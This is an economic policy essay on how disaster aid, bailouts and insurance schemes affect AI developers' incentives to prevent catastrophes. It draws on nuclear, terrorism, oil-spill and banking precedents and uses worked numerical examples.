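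Charity hazard occurs when people take less care, or buy less insurance, because they expect disaster aid. Suppose a family faces a 5% yearly chance of losing 100 in a flood, and insurance costs 6 a year. If the government will cover 80 of that loss, the family expects to lose only 1 a year without insurance, so it does not buy any.

Charity hazard can affect a company that is in no danger of bankruptcy. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion causes an accident that costs $12 billion. The government spends $2 billion on the emergency response and $3 billion on aid that reduces what the victims claim, and never asks the developer to repay it. The developer could have paid the full $12 billion but pays only $7 billion.

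By contrast, aid to the victims of a judgment-proof company may not change the company's incentives. If the $10 billion developer does $100 billion of harm and taxpayers give the victims the remaining $90 billion, the owners still lose their $10 billion. The aid makes the owners less careful only if it saves them some of that money. It could still do harm indirectly, because voters who expect the state to compensate them may put less pressure on legislators to make developers buy insurance.

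### Trout's conditions and the risk of a backlash

Trout's first condition for charity hazard is a disaster large enough to force an emergency response. He thinks AI risks meet this condition until researchers can rule out the worst ones. His second condition is an industry that seems too important to abandon. He thinks AI is increasingly likely to meet it, because administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to the economy and national security.

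Besides financial rescues, Trout counts as aid the emergency services that contain the damage, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts that help the industry recover. These other forms are harder to rule out in advance than a bailout. No government would let a power grid failure continue in order to discipline a developer, and a favourable contract signed a year later might look like ordinary purchasing.

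However, Trout considers a rescue less likely if a disaster leads to a regulatory backlash, as nuclear accidents have. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, stricter regulation slowed the growth of the American nuclear industry. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

A government can rescue a company even during a backlash against its industry. In 2012, the Japanese government put a trillion yen into TEPCO, the power company that owned the Fukushima nuclear plant, and took control of the company while most of the country's reactors stood idle. TEPCO's shareholders suffered heavy losses despite the rescue.

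A backlash also hurts companies that did nothing wrong, which weakens its deterrent effect on each company. Suppose five equally large developers would together lose $500 billion if an accident led to strict new rules. The developer that caused the accident would bear only $100 billion of that loss. Fear of a backlash therefore gives each developer some reason to be careful, but more reason to want its rivals to be careful.

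### Nuclear power

Nuclear operators paid the American government a fee for the accident cover it promised in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the fee depended only on a reactor's maximum power. The rate was $30 a year per megawatt of heat, so the operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year. The fee could influence how large a plant an operator built, but not how carefully the operator ran it.

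In 1975 Congress began to shift the government's commitment to help pay for nuclear accidents onto the industry. After a serious accident, operators would owe up to $5 million for each of their reactors. The federal share shrank as the industry grew and ended in 1982, when 80 reactors could provide $400 million on top of $160 million of private insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concern about charity hazard prompted the change. This supports Block's view that the government is no longer bound to pay when an accident at a commercial reactor exceeds the industry's coverage, even if people expect it to.

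The nuclear industry's shared layer of insurance gave operators little reason to watch one another. If an accident large enough to exhaust that layer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it cost them an average of $5,000 per reactor per year. Trout notes that operators did not regulate themselves effectively until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying, in advance of any accident, into a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders.

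This insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the accident. The institute inspects plants, and its findings affect their premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

It is unclear how much insurance contributed to the success, because the Three Mile Island accident had frightened the whole industry and federal regulators could close a plant that ignored the institute. American Nuclear Insurers, an older group of commercial insurers, was already monitoring operators before the accident and did not prevent it, although it may have prevented others.

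### Terrorism and the Deepwater Horizon spill

After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Under the current rules for large attacks, an insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums for the previous year, plus 20% of any further loss. An insurer that collected $1 billion in premiums and lost $700 million would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the rest, and the government would pay the remaining $400 million. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover money later through a surcharge on policies.

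Once an insurer has passed its deductible, each extra dollar of loss costs it only 20 cents, so it has less reason to avoid insuring many buildings in the same district. Trout cites research by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky that compared American insurers with those under similar schemes in other rich countries and found signs of moral hazard among the American ones.

The programme did get more businesses to buy terrorism insurance, as intended. Trout argues that this reduces charity hazard, because insured businesses depend less on disaster aid. But an insurer or a building's owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack, whereas a developer has a great deal over how safe its models are. The same subsidy could therefore do more harm in AI.

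The Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows a government making the responsible company pay. In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Federal law capped liability for most economic damage at $75 million, but BP, the well's main owner, waived the cap. Under pressure from the White House, it set up a $20 billion compensation fund, and the disaster eventually cost it more than $65 billion.

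Trout examines the case briefly and concludes that public aid was quite limited. BP relied on the government's emergency services, but officials billed it for the response. The company also recorded a tax credit of almost $10 billion against its first estimate of the costs, so taxpayers bore part of the loss indirectly, as they do when any company deducts a loss from its taxable income.

BP had enough money to pay for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and no promise of a rescue, yet the accident still happened. A national commission blamed poor management at BP and its contractors. Liability can therefore fail to make a company careful enough even when it pays for nearly all the harm. A small oil company would have gone bankrupt after the same spill and left most of the bill to others.

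### What insurers cover now

Ordinary business insurance probably covers most of the harm AI has done so far, such as bad advice and copyright infringement, even though few policies mention AI. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers are adding more exclusions as losses rise. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, has prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies.

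Other insurers see AI as a chance to sell new policies. Startups such as Armilla and Testudo and large firms such as Chubb and Munich Re insure against small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products. Their checks on a product may help business customers judge whether it is safe.

Catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Existing policies nearly always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also treat all lawsuits over the same mistake as one claim. With a limit of $5 million per claim, an error that leads to 50 lawsuits costs the insurer $5 million, not $250 million.

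An insurance exclusion gives a developer that can pay for an accident more reason to prevent it, because no insurer will share the cost. If the developer cannot pay, the exclusion leaves the loss with the victims and removes an insurer that might have inspected the developer's work.

### Karp's prediction of nationalisation

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armed forces. In September 2026, he told CNBC that the American government must take more responsibility for the risks of advanced AI because developers could otherwise face unlimited claims for damages, according to *Palantir-vd:ns radikala lösning* (Stenlund, 2026). He expected major developers to ask the government to nationalise them instead of selling shares to the public, according to *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) CEO Alex Karp Says Major AI Firms May Skip IPOs* (Prior, 2026). *Palantir CEO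 Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO* (Amir, 2026) reports that he gave liability as the main reason OpenAI would stay private.

Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later, so the risk of such claims does not always keep a developer private, though Karp could still be right about OpenAI.

Limited liability weakens his argument because it protects shareholders from unlimited claims against their company. If investors saw a 1% chance each year that a claim would wipe out the company, they would want roughly one percentage point more in yearly returns. They would pay less for the shares but not necessarily refuse to buy them.

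Owners would welcome nationalisation only if the government paid more than their shares were worth given the risks, which would be a rescue. If they expected such a rescue after a disaster, they would have less reason to prevent the disaster.

Karp had already predicted nationalisation for a reason other than liability. In June he said that full public ownership of AI companies would become the mainstream position on the left within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI*).

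### Protecting companies that report cyberattacks

In November 2026 the White House's AI task force recommended limiting regulators' power to penalise companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a think-tank newsletter, says the task force wanted agencies to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. The task force argued that AI may have made existing security standards outdated.

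This would protect a bank or hospital that had been hacked, not the developer of the model the hackers used. A presidential memo followed in December, giving agencies 12 months to encourage such reports and ease companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). An official said companies would still have to repair the damage and prevent a recurrence (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*).

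Waiving fines for companies that report breaches can make other companies safer but the reporting company less careful. Suppose a breach would cost a company 15 in repairs and lost business and another 10 in fines. A precaution that costs 2 and reduces the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points saves the company 2.5 on average, so it is worth buying. If reporting the breach cancels the fine, the precaution saves only 1.5, and the company doesn't buy it. But an early report might warn a hundred other companies about the same attack.

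Congress is considering related protections. A coalition of 35 industry groups wants it to extend liability safeguards for businesses that share cyberattack data with the government, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A Senate proposal would go further and limit both the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to take action against them. The privacy campaign group EPIC objects in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the rapid spread of AI makes this a bad time for such a law. Unlike the task force's recommendation, the proposal could reduce what AI developers pay for harm to others, if it covered them.

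### Charging developers before a disaster

One of Trout's two proposals for making developers pay for catastrophic risks in advance, set out in a 2024 paper, is for the government to insure those risks and charge a fee for each training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. If experts estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model would do $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion. A developer that halved the risk would save $500 million. Without the fee, a developer worth $10 billion would gain only $5 million from the same precaution, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

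Because nobody has records of past AI catastrophes, Trout would ask outside experts and the developers themselves to estimate the risks. He would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives high scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents predict that 10% of the group will call a risk high, and 25% do. That answer scores ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.92. The other 75% call the risk low, against a prediction of 90%, so their answer scores ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.18. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, so respondents can expect to score highest by answering honestly.

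Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent. He would spend part of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. Each project's total would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra, but one that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million.

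Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and also mentions individual fees. If the fee depended only on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, a flaw Trout criticises in the nuclear fees. The government also could not compensate anyone after human extinction, so for the worst risks the fee would be a tax on danger and not insurance.

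In the 2025 paper, Trout prefers a law that requires the leading developers to insure against catastrophes and encourages them to form a specialised mutual. The mutual could pay for safety research that benefits all its members but that none has enough reason to fund alone. It would also have no stake in which member won the race for customers. Its cover would stop at about $20 billion, so the government scheme could still apply to larger disasters.

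Suppose five equal members of a mutual share the cost of a $20 billion accident. Each pays $4 billion, which gives it a strong reason to inspect the other four. But the member that caused the accident also pays only $4 billion. If it could have paid the full $20 billion itself, joining the mutual gives it less reason to be careful, unless the mutual charges careless members more.

The mutual could find it very hard to set the right price. If the chance of a $20 billion accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, cover should cost $20 million, but if it is 1 in 100, cover should cost $200 million. The largest developers could afford either price, but a mistake could make the reward for taking care ten times too small. Insurers usually charge more when they are unsure of the odds. They can also demand safety tests or refuse cover without knowing the exact risk.

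Insurers may also use their political influence, as some have by lobbying for stricter safety rules, which reduce their claims. A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would be more likely to share their interest in looser rules. In the 1950s, nuclear operators and insurers told the government that the industry would not be viable without public backing. AI companies could similarly demand a limit on their liability in return for buying insurance, and politicians might treat the insurance as a reason to regulate less. Trout does not want insurance to replace regulation entirely.

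The strongest evidence against these plans is that insurers often monitor their customers badly. Trout cites work by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz on insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes instead of reducing risks. He wants one insurer for all the leading developers so that none can move to a more lenient rival. He would also ban insurers owned by a single policyholder, since the developer would be checking itself. But the members of a mutual might all prefer lower premiums and quicker releases to strict inspections, especially if they expected the government to pay for anything above $20 billion.

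## Ways of making risk-takers bear or share losses

Insurance and advance fees could make developers pay for disasters before they happen. Governments have tried or considered more arrangements for financial losses, nearly all for banks. Most of these change what owners, lenders or managers stand to lose, and a few make it easier for officials to refuse a rescue.

### More of the owners' money

More equity gives owners more to lose by gambling. In the data-centre example, the owners put in 20 of the 100 and choose between a safe plan that returns 112 and a risky one with a 40% chance of returning only 30. The stake that would make owners prefer the safe plan depends on how likely lenders think a free rescue is:

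| Chance that the state repays lenders after a failure | Owners' money needed |
|---:|---:|
| 13% | 20 |
| 25% | 42 |
| 50% | 54 |
| 100% | 60 |

The stake needed to deter the gamble more than doubles when lenders' estimate of the chance of rescue rises from 13% to 25%, then grows slowly as the estimate rises further. A regulator who did not know lenders' estimate could therefore require a stake of 60, which would deter the gamble in every case. But many companies could not raise that much from shareholders, so some good projects would not be built.

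A thick equity cushion also helps after a loss. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, criticises international regulators for overlooking debt overhang, where old debts stop a company from funding worthwhile projects. Suppose a company has assets of 70 and debts of 80, and could spend 10 on a project that returns 15. New shareholders who supplied the 10 would own a company worth 85 that owes 80. They would get back only 5, so they would refuse and the project would not go ahead. With debts of 50, the same company could fund it easily.

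No regulator sets a minimum level of equity for AI developers or data-centre companies. A technology firm could easily avoid a simple rule by leaving the debt in a separate project company and guaranteeing it. For example, a rule that covered only Nvidia's own borrowing would leave out its $118 billion of guarantees. Regulators could instead require banks and insurers to hold more capital against loans to data centres with little equity, though private credit funds might then make those loans.

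The claim that equity makes a bank's owners behave better is hard to prove, because a bank with more equity would fail less often even if its owners behaved as before. An older American rule makes it possible to separate the two effects.

### Making shareholders pay twice

From the early 19th century until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100. Shareholders paid this extra money only after the failure, so it could not have kept the bank open. So if banks with double liability failed less often, their owners or managers had probably been more careful.

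In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. The banks were in six states with ordinary limited liability, including New Jersey and Missouri, and six neighbouring states with double liability. The comparison was between banks of similar size in the same Federal Reserve district. Distress, which included closures, forced mergers and emergency share sales, was 29% more common at the limited-liability banks. The limited-liability banks were also 20% more likely to close for good and 69% more likely to end in a takeover.

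National banks had double liability everywhere, so Aldunate and colleagues used them to check whether local shocks explained the result, and it held. In 1928, the limited-liability banks had not borrowed more or kept less cash than double-liability banks. Their extra risk may have come from worse loans, or from gambles they took once losses began. Frightened depositors may also have withdrawn their money from them sooner.

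This is good evidence, but earlier studies had different results. Richard Grossman found that states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times and fewer in crises, while Kris Mitchener found no significant relationship between liability and bank closures from 1929 to 1933. One reason to give more weight to the result from Aldunate and colleagues is that they have data on individual banks and closer comparison groups. In theory, making shareholders liable could either reduce or increase risk. It could increase risk because depositors who can claim against shareholders have less reason to watch the bank, and because the shares may end up with people who have little to seize.

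In the data-centre example, if a rescue is certain and the owners would owe the state another 20 after a failure, the risky plan is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40 to them. The safe plan is worth 32, so they still choose the risky one. They would choose the safe plan only if the extra liability exceeded 40, which is twice their original stake.

Collecting additional money from an AI developer's shareholders after it fails would be difficult. Bank directors in the 1920s typically owned large stakes, whereas a listed developer has shareholders around the world who know little about its decisions and can sell in seconds. Some states kept shareholders liable for up to a year after they sold, but tracing millions of trades would be much harder. A narrower version, in which the sponsors of a data-centre company promise additional money if it fails, looks more practical because the sponsors choose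 the plan and lenders know where to find them.

Double liability also became very unpopular. During the Depression, shareholders who had taken no part in running a failed bank received bills when they could least afford them. Lawmakers turned to deposit insurance and supervision, and soon repealed double liability.

### Turning lenders into owners

Bail-in puts the loss on creditors without closing the firm. Suppose the data-centre company's assets have fallen to 30 and it owes 80. An authority cancels the old shares and converts 60 of the debt into new ones. The company now owes 20, and the lenders whose debt was converted own shares worth 10. They have lost 50, but the company can keep operating and nobody has to sell the building in a hurry.

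Lenders who expect to bear losses should charge risky borrowers more. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) found that they do, at least in part. Investors demanded higher yields on bank bonds that would absorb losses first, and the extra yield was larger for riskier banks.

Bail-in requires enough debt to convert into equity, and creditors who can survive the loss. Insurers and pension funds hold much of the debt on AI data centres. If the loss threatened them too, officials might protect them, and lenders could predict that. Also, no authority has the power to convert an AI company's debts over a weekend, though Chapter 11 bankruptcy does much the same thing more slowly.

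A milder arrangement is loss-sharing, in which the state rescues lenders but leaves them with a fixed part of the loss. If they bore 20% of their shortfall in a certain rescue, they would need a repayment *F* such that

0.6*F* + 0.4 × (0.8*F* + 0.2 × 30) = 80

which gives *F* = 84.3, instead of the 80 they would ask for with full protection. The owners hardly notice the difference.

### Paying for protection, and three designs compared

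A government could also keep lenders fully protected and charge the owners what the public would pay on average, which is 20 for the risky plan and nothing for the safe one. A company without spare cash could pay only after a success, so the government would have to charge it 33.3 then to collect the same average.

The comparison below assumes that a rescue is certain, that lenders and the state can see the plan, and that lenders only break even. Profit here means what owners have left after recovering their own money, so the safe plan always earns them 12.

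| Arrangement | Lenders ask for on risky plan | Owners' average profit from risky plan | Average net cost to the state | Owners choose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Free rescue | 80.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 | Risky |
| Fee equal to expected public payment | 80.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | Safe |
| Lenders bear 20% of shortfall | 84.3 | 25.4 | 17.4 | Risky |
| Owners put in 40 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | Risky |
| Owners put in 60 | 40.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | Either |

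Lenders would have to expect to bear about 87% of the shortfall before the owners changed their minds, so a 20% loss share changes the outcome only if lenders put the chance of a rescue between roughly 13% and 16%. The share does give lenders a reason to check what the owners are doing. Lenders who assumed the safe plan and asked for 80 would lose 4 on average if the owners secretly gambled, whereas with full protection they would lose nothing.

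The fee works best in the table because the state knows the odds. If officials thought the chance of failure was 30% instead of 40%, they would charge 15, and the risky plan would earn the owners 13, enough to make the gamble attractive again. An error of ten percentage points would not be unusual for an AI data centre, whose value depends on demand several years away. A flat fee, like the one Bolivian banks paid for deposit insurance, would not deter the gamble at all.

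Charging companies may also strengthen the hopes of rescue that the government meant to discourage, because a company that has paid for years can say it bought its protection. The government could call the charge a tax and promise nothing in return, but lenders might still take it as a sign that a rescue would come.

### Terms for owners and managers

The state can also attach conditions to a rescue, such as cancelling the old shares. But the owners in the data-centre example still gamble, even though a rescue would cancel their shares. Conditions can also target managers, who may own few shares and care mainly about pay.

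Suppose a company holds back 10 of a manager's pay until it has repaid its lenders. The risky plan, which has a 60% chance of success, then costs her 4 on average, and the safe plan costs her nothing. A bonus of more than 6.7 for success would outweigh that expected loss. Holding back pay therefore discourages her from choosing the risky plan only if the company's board does not offer a bonus that large.

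Some historical evidence supports making managers liable. Aldunate and colleagues cite research by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran on New England banks in the 1870s. Banks whose managers had less personal liability made riskier loans and lost more capital after the panic of 1873.

Bailout conditions can affect earlier choices only if they are predictable. *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (2016) would have officials weigh moral hazard, economic damage, unequal treatment of firms and fair procedure. These considerations are sensible, but an official weighing them all just before markets open may well soften the terms to get a deal. In the Credit Suisse rescue, shareholders kept some value that they would have lost in a bail-in.

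A further limit is that penalties may apply only to unlawful conduct. On 28 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters announced a resolution urging Congress to oppose rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that fail because of AI investments. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that the resolution also calls for civil or criminal accountability for executives whose unlawful conduct contributed to a failure, and for efforts to recover profits from wrongdoing. These measures could deter fraud, but they would not affect an executive who borrowed heavily, disclosed the debt and was wrong about demand.

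### Why a ban on rescues may not last

The Casar–Waters resolution is nonbinding and leaves existing laws on federal assistance unchanged. A statute would be stronger, but a later Congress could repeal it or pass an exception. Congress passed new laws to help Lockheed in 1971 and banks in 2008, and if a ban had been in place, Congress would only have needed to add a clause overriding it.

Chari and Kehoe (2016), in *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts*, consider it infeasible for governments to commit themselves by law to refusing bailouts. They expect a government that faces widespread bankruptcies to find a way to pay, whatever the statute says. Law can also change quickly, as it did in Switzerland when the government issued an emergency decree to merge Credit Suisse with UBS, suspending the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal.

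That may be too pessimistic about laws that only make a rescue harder. In the two-step game, a ban would work if it reduced the payoff from a rescue by more than 20 through political damage or delay. A ban can also change the form of help. Since 2010 American law has prevented the Federal Reserve from creating an emergency loan programme to save one particular firm. In March 2023 the Federal Reserve opened a programme to banks in general.

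Officials could also evade a ban on AI rescues by giving covert help, such as a generous computing contract with a failing developer. To prevent that, the law would have to define a fair price for a service with few sellers.

### Making failure less damaging

A government that cannot commit in advance to refusing a rescue can still prepare for a crisis in ways that make it prefer to refuse. If preparation cut the damage to outsiders from 60 to 30, the loss from refusing would be smaller than the 40 that a rescue costs. Firms could foresee this and would choose the cautious plan. Even if preparation cost 1 each time, the total for everyone would be 9, compared with 8 when firms count on a rescue.

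Banks write plans for their own closure. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) stresses that a failing bank must be able to give possible buyers information quickly and keep key staff. Both abilities would matter at least as much for an AI developer. A buyer could copy its models in hours, but might struggle to run or improve them if the engineers had left. A useful plan would also specify who pays for electricity and computing in the first weeks, and which customers have priority.

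Customers can reduce the damage from a supplier's failure by keeping a second supplier. The law might need to require hospitals and ministries to do this, because they would have to pay for a backup against a failure that may never happen.

The other step is to limit how much any lender can lose. Suppose an insurer has capital of 10 and holds 40 of AI debt, and a crash destroys 40% of that debt's value. The insurer loses 16 and fails. If its holdings were capped at 20, it would lose 8 and survive, so officials would have less reason to protect the borrower or the insurer. The cap would have to cover shares, bonds and guarantees that depend on the same demand, and nobody has complete information on those links. A June 2026 bill would direct a federal research office to collect data on them from financial companies, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce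 the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The data would make limits possible, but the bill covers only reporting.

### Regulating because governments cannot commit

Chari and Kehoe take the government's weakness as given and ask what regulation could do about it. Their argument, which they set out formally in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2013), runs as follows:

1. Investors cannot see how hard a manager works to keep a firm healthy. Debt disciplines her, because she loses her position if the firm goes bankrupt.
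2. Bankruptcy wastes resources, so a well-meaning government will prevent it once it threatens.
3. Managers and investors foresee this and write contracts that demand less effort.
4. The more debt firms have in total, the more a crisis would destroy and the more the government will intervene. No single firm counts its own contribution to that total.

The fourth step, which they call a debt-size externality, is their addition to earlier work. Suppose each extra $100 million of debt raises the expected cost of future rescues by $5 million, which 50 healthy firms will share through taxes. The firm that borrows counts only its own share, $100,000, so it borrows too much even if healthy firms, rather than the public, pay for every rescue.

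Chari and Kehoe find that bail-in powers are not enough. If creditors bear the losses, taxpayers are spared and lenders have reason to be careful again, but each firm still ignores how its growth affects the scale of the next intervention. They also dislike giving officials discretion to rewrite private contracts. They propose a limit on each firm's debt relative to its equity, plus a tax on its size. If regulators set both correctly, the government no longer gains by intervening, so no one has to trust it to hold back.

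Their model of financial firms supports the general idea of acting before a crisis, but it does not show how large the limit or tax should be for an AI company. A tax on size would fall equally on a developer that had grown by selling something useful and one that had grown by borrowing. A firm could also reduce the tax without reducing the danger by splitting its data centres among separate companies that all relied on one guarantor.

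Regulation is also hard to time. Chari and Kehoe conclude that it should be tightest when bankruptcies would destroy the most value, which can be in a recession or a boom, depending on the assumptions. For AI, that is probably during the boom, when companies are taking on debt and politicians least want to slow them down.

### The 2021 evaluation and the failures of 2023

After 2008 the G20 countries adopted three sets of reforms for their most important banks: more capital and loss-absorbing debt, closer supervision, and procedures for closing a bank without public money. The Financial Stability Board (2021), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, evaluated the results. It concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and the danger to the financial system without serious side effects, though gaps remained.

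The board acknowledged that the evidence was indirect, because few banks had gone through the new procedures. Its 2020 draft had also found that large banks' borrowing advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as high as before the crisis. According to the draft, investors had underpriced risk before the crisis, which makes that period a poor benchmark. The average globally important bank also still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions, which would complicate any closure.

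Two years later, Credit Suisse's crisis tested the procedures. Swiss officials had valued the bank twice and prepared the legal documents for a bail-in, which would have turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into capital. The Financial Stability Board found that they could have carried it out that weekend. The officials chose the merger because they doubted that a bail-in would restore confidence. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

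A plan discourages risk only if lenders expect officials to use it, and Swiss officials had months to prepare but still preferred something else. The board, which wrote the standards, is therefore being generous when it regards the episode as proof that its framework is sound because it gave the Swiss a workable alternative. The reforms did achieve some of their aims. Shareholders lost most of their money, and UBS gave up the state's 9-billion-franc loss guarantee in August 2023 before it had cost taxpayers anything.

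Even the bail-in plan included a state-guaranteed loan facility of 100 billion francs. Hellwig had already listed funding during a bank's closure and the politics of closing it among the gaps in the reforms. An AI company in bankruptcy would also need cash to keep its service running, though far less.

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed in the United States the same spring, were not on the list of globally important banks. Regulators therefore had little planning information, and the banks lacked the long-term debt that could have absorbed losses. Officials protected uninsured depositors at the first two mainly because other banks had similar business models or funding, not because of their size. A list of large AI firms would also miss this too-many-to-fail problem.

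In its 2021 evaluation, the Financial Stability Board also warned that stricter rules for banks might have shifted lending risk to other institutions. This matters for AI because private credit funds and insurers, which are not covered by those rules, finance many data centres.

### The case for more protection

All these arrangements can go too far. In the two-step game, caution prevented every crisis, which is optimistic. Suppose cautious firms still face a 2% chance of one. If the state could commit to refusing rescue, firms would choose caution, and the expected total payoff would be 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. If the state always rescued them, they would gamble, and the expected total would be 8. A small chance of a crisis despite caution is therefore enough to make refusing rescue slightly worse than the moral hazard it prevents.

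Orderly failure changes that result. If preparing for it halved the damage to outsiders, the total under a firm refusal to rescue would be 8.4. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban on rescues without such preparation, which leaves a crisis as destructive as before.

Some economists think public help in a crisis can be efficient. Chari and Kehoe contrast their model with one by Todd Keister, in which the government should support financial institutions in bad times. Institutions that expect this support keep too little cash, so Keister would tax that behaviour and keep providing the support. The disagreement is partly about whether private contracts would handle a crisis well without government support, which few officials wanted to test after Lehman collapsed.

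Making risk expensive can also stop projects that are worth building. Suppose the risky data centre has a 70% chance of success, which raises its average return to 121, well above the safe plan's 112. The correct fee for a guaranteed rescue is 15, but officials who put the chance of failure at 50% instead of 30% would charge 25. That would leave the owners an average profit of 11, so they would choose the safe plan, which earns them 12, and the country would lose 9 on average.

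A cautious policy does the most harm if a project benefits people who never pay for it, as cheap fibre-optic cable did after the telecoms bust. An AI developer could reasonably claim that its research does the same. But that is an argument for a grant or a prize, which the company receives whether or not it fails, rather than for protection against losses. Such protection gives the most to the projects most likely to lose money, which are not usually the ones that benefit others most.
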